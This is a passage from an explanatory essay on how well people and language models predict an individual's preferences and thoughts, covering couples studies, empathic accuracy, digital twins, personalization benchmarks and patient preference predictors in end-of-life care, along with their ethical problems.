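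Older participants predicted their partner's rating correctly only 36.5% of the time, although guessing the most popular rating in their age group would have been right 44.1% of the time. This seems to be partly due to projection. When partners rated an item differently, older participants predicted their own rating 48.0% of the time, compared with 37.2% for younger participants.

In a much larger study, by contrast, couples who had been together longer predicted slightly better. Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter (2018), in *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples*, had 1,427 German couples predict each other's liking for common foods such as honey, licorice and tofu sausage. Thirty extra years together reduced the average error by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Neither study followed couples over time, and the foods in the second were much more familiar, so the safest reading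 is that decades together make surprisingly little difference to accuracy.

Researchers can isolate knowledge of the person more directly by breaking up the pairs. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, asked one member of each of 57 dating couples to fill in questionnaires as the other would. (One questionnaire, on sexual history, covered 46 of the couples.) They then compared the predictions with the answers of the actual partner and with those of a randomly chosen person of the same sex as the partner. These are the average correlations:

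| Questionnaire | Own partner | Random person |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual history | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Self-esteem | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Abilities and looks | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Liking for various activities | 0.57 | 0.28 |

People's predictions fit their own partner better than a stranger in every case, so they did know something about that person. But about half of their apparent accuracy on activities would also have applied to a stranger, presumably because most students would rather go to a bar than clean their room. The self-esteem questionnaire had the highest score and the smallest difference between partner and stranger.

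Another method is to estimate how much each source contributes to a prediction. In a simple version,

prediction = b₁ × average taste + b₂ × own taste + b₃ × partner's taste

Suppose Ben predicts how Ana will rate a film from 1 to 5, and his three weights are 0.5 for the average rating, 0.4 for his own rating and 0.1 for Ana's actual rating. The average rating is 3, and Ben gives the film 5. If Ana would give it 1, he predicts 1.5 + 2 + 0.1 = 3.6. If she would give it 5, he predicts 4.0. Only the 0.4 difference reflects any knowledge of Ana. In *Accuracy and bias in the perception of the partner*, Kenny and Acitelli (2001) measured accuracy and assumed similarity together in 238 couples, and pointed out that a bias can sometimes lead to accuracy. For example, if Ben and Ana have similar tastes, his projection will usually be right, and he'll have no reason to notice that he is projecting.

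### Surer, but hardly more accurate

Knowing somebody longer makes people more confident in their predictions about them. In a second study, Swann and Gill followed 40 college roommates who had not known each other before the semester. Over six weeks, their average confidence in their predictions rose from 63% to 70%. The average correlation between their predictions and their roommates' answers rose from about 0.42 to 0.47, which could be chance (p = 0.12), though with only 40 people the study could have missed a modest improvement. Confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy on three of the four questionnaires, among both roommates and dating couples.

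Swann and Gill think that people's confidence depends on how rich a picture they have of somebody, whether or not the details are relevant. Learning that a boyfriend gives to charity and goes to church may make his girlfriend surer that he has had few sexual partners, even if neither habit is related to how many he has had.

Knowing a partner well may even make their preferences harder to predict. Davy Lerouge and Luk Warlop tested this with couples who predicted each other's taste in bedroom furniture. According to CBS News' *Why Our Loved Ones Hate Our Gifts*, half of the participants were told they were predicting a stranger's taste, although it was really their partner's, and they tended to do better than the half who knew. In further experiments, participants learned their partner's actual opinion after each prediction. They took in this information but didn't use it for the next item.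 *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences* attributes this to people recalling what they already "knew" about their partner, which was less useful than what they had just heard.

Participants in the study of unusual dishes and films overestimated both how well they understood their partner and how well their partner understood them. They thought they had correctly predicted 61.7% of their partner's ratings and expected their partner to predict 63.9% of theirs, but the actual accuracy was 40.2%.

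### Guessing what someone is thinking

Thoughts can change within seconds, much faster than tastes. In the 1990s, William Ickes and colleagues developed a way to test how well people follow each other's thoughts. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* and *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* describe the method. A camera records a conversation, then one person, the target, watches the recording and writes down what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments. The other person watches the same recording and guesses what the target wrote. Ickes called this ability *empathic accuracy*, though some researchers now prefer *inferential accuracy* because people can also use the ability against others, as poker players do.

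Independent judges give each guess 2 points if it is essentially the same as what the target wrote, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different. The score is the percentage of possible points. For example, ten guesses of which two are essentially the same, three similar and five different would earn 7 out of 20 points, or 35%. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged 20.33% when guessing their partner's thoughts.

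Guessing a free-form thought is much harder than choosing one of four ratings, and the target's own report is not a perfect record, so the score is less dismal than it looks. It also needs a baseline. If a couple are arguing about money, the guess "she is annoyed about money" may earn a point at almost any moment. A researcher can check for this by shuffling a person's guesses among the moments in the recording and scoring them again. The shuffled score reflects the topic and the general mood, and only the amount by which the original score exceeds it shows that the guesser followed changes in the target's thoughts.

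### Computers that predict a particular person

In a well-known early comparison between people and computers, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell in 2015 used a program to predict people's personality scores from the Facebook pages they had liked. The program's predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's descriptions of themselves. Judgments by friends, relatives and others who knew them averaged 0.49, and spouses' judgments reached 0.58. Because these correlations compare different people on the same trait, a program can't get a high correlation by giving everyone the average score, though it could still benefit from clues to someone's age or gender. The comparison somewhat favored the computer, because the human judges filled in a much shorter questionnaire than the people they were judging.

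Language models have made it possible to predict a person's answers to almost any question. A *digital twin* is a language model given a large amount of information about a real person so that it can answer as that person would. To build such twins, Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues reported 19 new studies in which people and their twins answered the same questions.

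The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were models that knew only basic facts such as age, sex and income. This measure of accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, so it rewards guesses near the middle of people's answers. Suppose four people answer 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their twins all answer 4. The average error is half a point out of a possible six, so the twins are about 92% accurate even though they don't distinguish between the four people.

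The correlation across individuals does measure whether they can tell people apart, and it averaged only about 0.2. That corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. The detailed personal information did help on this measure, so the twins had learned something about individuals, only not very much. (The 0.57 for dating couples isn't comparable. It is a correlation across activities for one person, and knowing that most people prefer parties to cleaning is enough to raise it.)

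In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model matched their answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, a measure that sensibly allows for people's inconsistency. With only demographic facts, the model reached about 71% on the same measure, so the two-hour interviews added only about 14 points.

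A personal assistant has a more natural source of information in its past conversations with a user. Siyan Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use information from earlier in a conversation. In their test, a user reveals a preference and later asks a question whose usual answer would be wrong for them. For example, someone who hates crowds might ask what to see in Paris. This is a good design because a model that gives the popular answer scores almost nothing. When only ten exchanges about other things separated the preference from the question, most models respected the preference less than 10% of the time. Reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped a lot, as reminders did with the SimpleToM stories.

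Those models are now old, and later in 2025 Bowen Jiang and colleagues tested newer ones on preferences that users had only implied in long chat histories about other matters. Leading models were right between 37% and 48% of the time. A small model reached 53% after special training, so much of the difficulty may come from how models are trained. The models tested in *ProactBench* had similar trouble with unstated needs.

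A further test would give the model a different user's history. If the model still chose the right answer nearly as often, it would be relying on what most people want, like the dating partners whose predictions partly fitted strangers. Such tests also often use invented users whose tastes were written by a language model, and real people may fit their stereotypes less neatly.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

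If relatives predict treatment choices no better than a guess based on what most people prefer, a computer could perhaps make some of these predictions. In 2007, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a simple rule, which assumes that patients want a life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. The rule was about as accurate as surrogates, without using any information about the individual patient.

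A *patient preference predictor* would refine this by using survey data to base its prediction on facts such as the patient's age, illness and religion. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues went further, proposing to train a language model on a patient's own writing, such as emails and medical records, but they reported no results from patients. To justify the extra data, such a model would have to predict a patient's choice more accurately than both the majority's choice and the choice of similar patients. It should also do clearly worse when given somebody else's emails.

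Supporters hope that predictors would bring treatment closer to what patients want and make the decision less of a burden for families. A review of 2,854 surrogates by Wendler and Annette Rid, reported by HealthDay, found that deciding for someone else often has negative emotional effects that last for months and sometimes years. It is less clear that a prediction would relieve these effects. It might reassure a daughter who doubts her decision, but if she overrules it, she may have another reason to feel guilty.

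In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates supported the use of a predictor. But they wanted surrogates to decide how to use its prediction, and they worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care or that it might be biased against minorities. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Their approach may not be unusual, since *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. A surrogate may therefore choose differently from the patient without having misjudged what the patient wanted.

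The philosophical objection is that a correct prediction may still fail to respect a patient's autonomy. In 2018, Nathaniel Sharadin compared such predictions to convicting someone on statistics alone. If 80% of the people in a stadium got in without paying, a court would not convict a random spectator, even though he is probably guilty. Critics say doctors likewise shouldn't treat a man as someone who would refuse a ventilator merely because most men like him would, but should ask what his own values imply.

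Defenders can reply that patients care about getting the treatment they would have chosen, and that a wrong guess is no better for coming from careful thought about their values. Relatives also rely, knowingly or not, on what most people want. This is a good answer to the charge that statistics are disrespectful in themselves, but a rule that follows the majority is still wrong about everyone with unusual wishes. Relatives don't protect these people much either, since the surrogates in the stroke scenarios recognized only one refusal out of five, but a daughter can at least tell the doctors that her father once refused this very treatment.

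A predictor that learns from someone's emails might find such evidence too, which is the best argument for the personalized version. But using private messages also creates the hardest problems of consent and privacy. An unconscious patient can't give permission, and the messages may contain things the patient never wanted the family to know. They also contain the words of other people, who haven't consented either. Once the model exists, an insurer or a relative who stands to inherit might want to consult it about other matters.

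Asking people in advance would solve part of this problem. They could say whether they want a predictor, which records it may use and whether it may overrule their family. But anyone willing to answer those questions could also write down which treatments they want, and a stated wish should count for more than a predicted one. Hospitals, however, often fail to act on stated wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which patients' expressed preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. Better predictions would not have helped those patients, because they had already said what they wanted.
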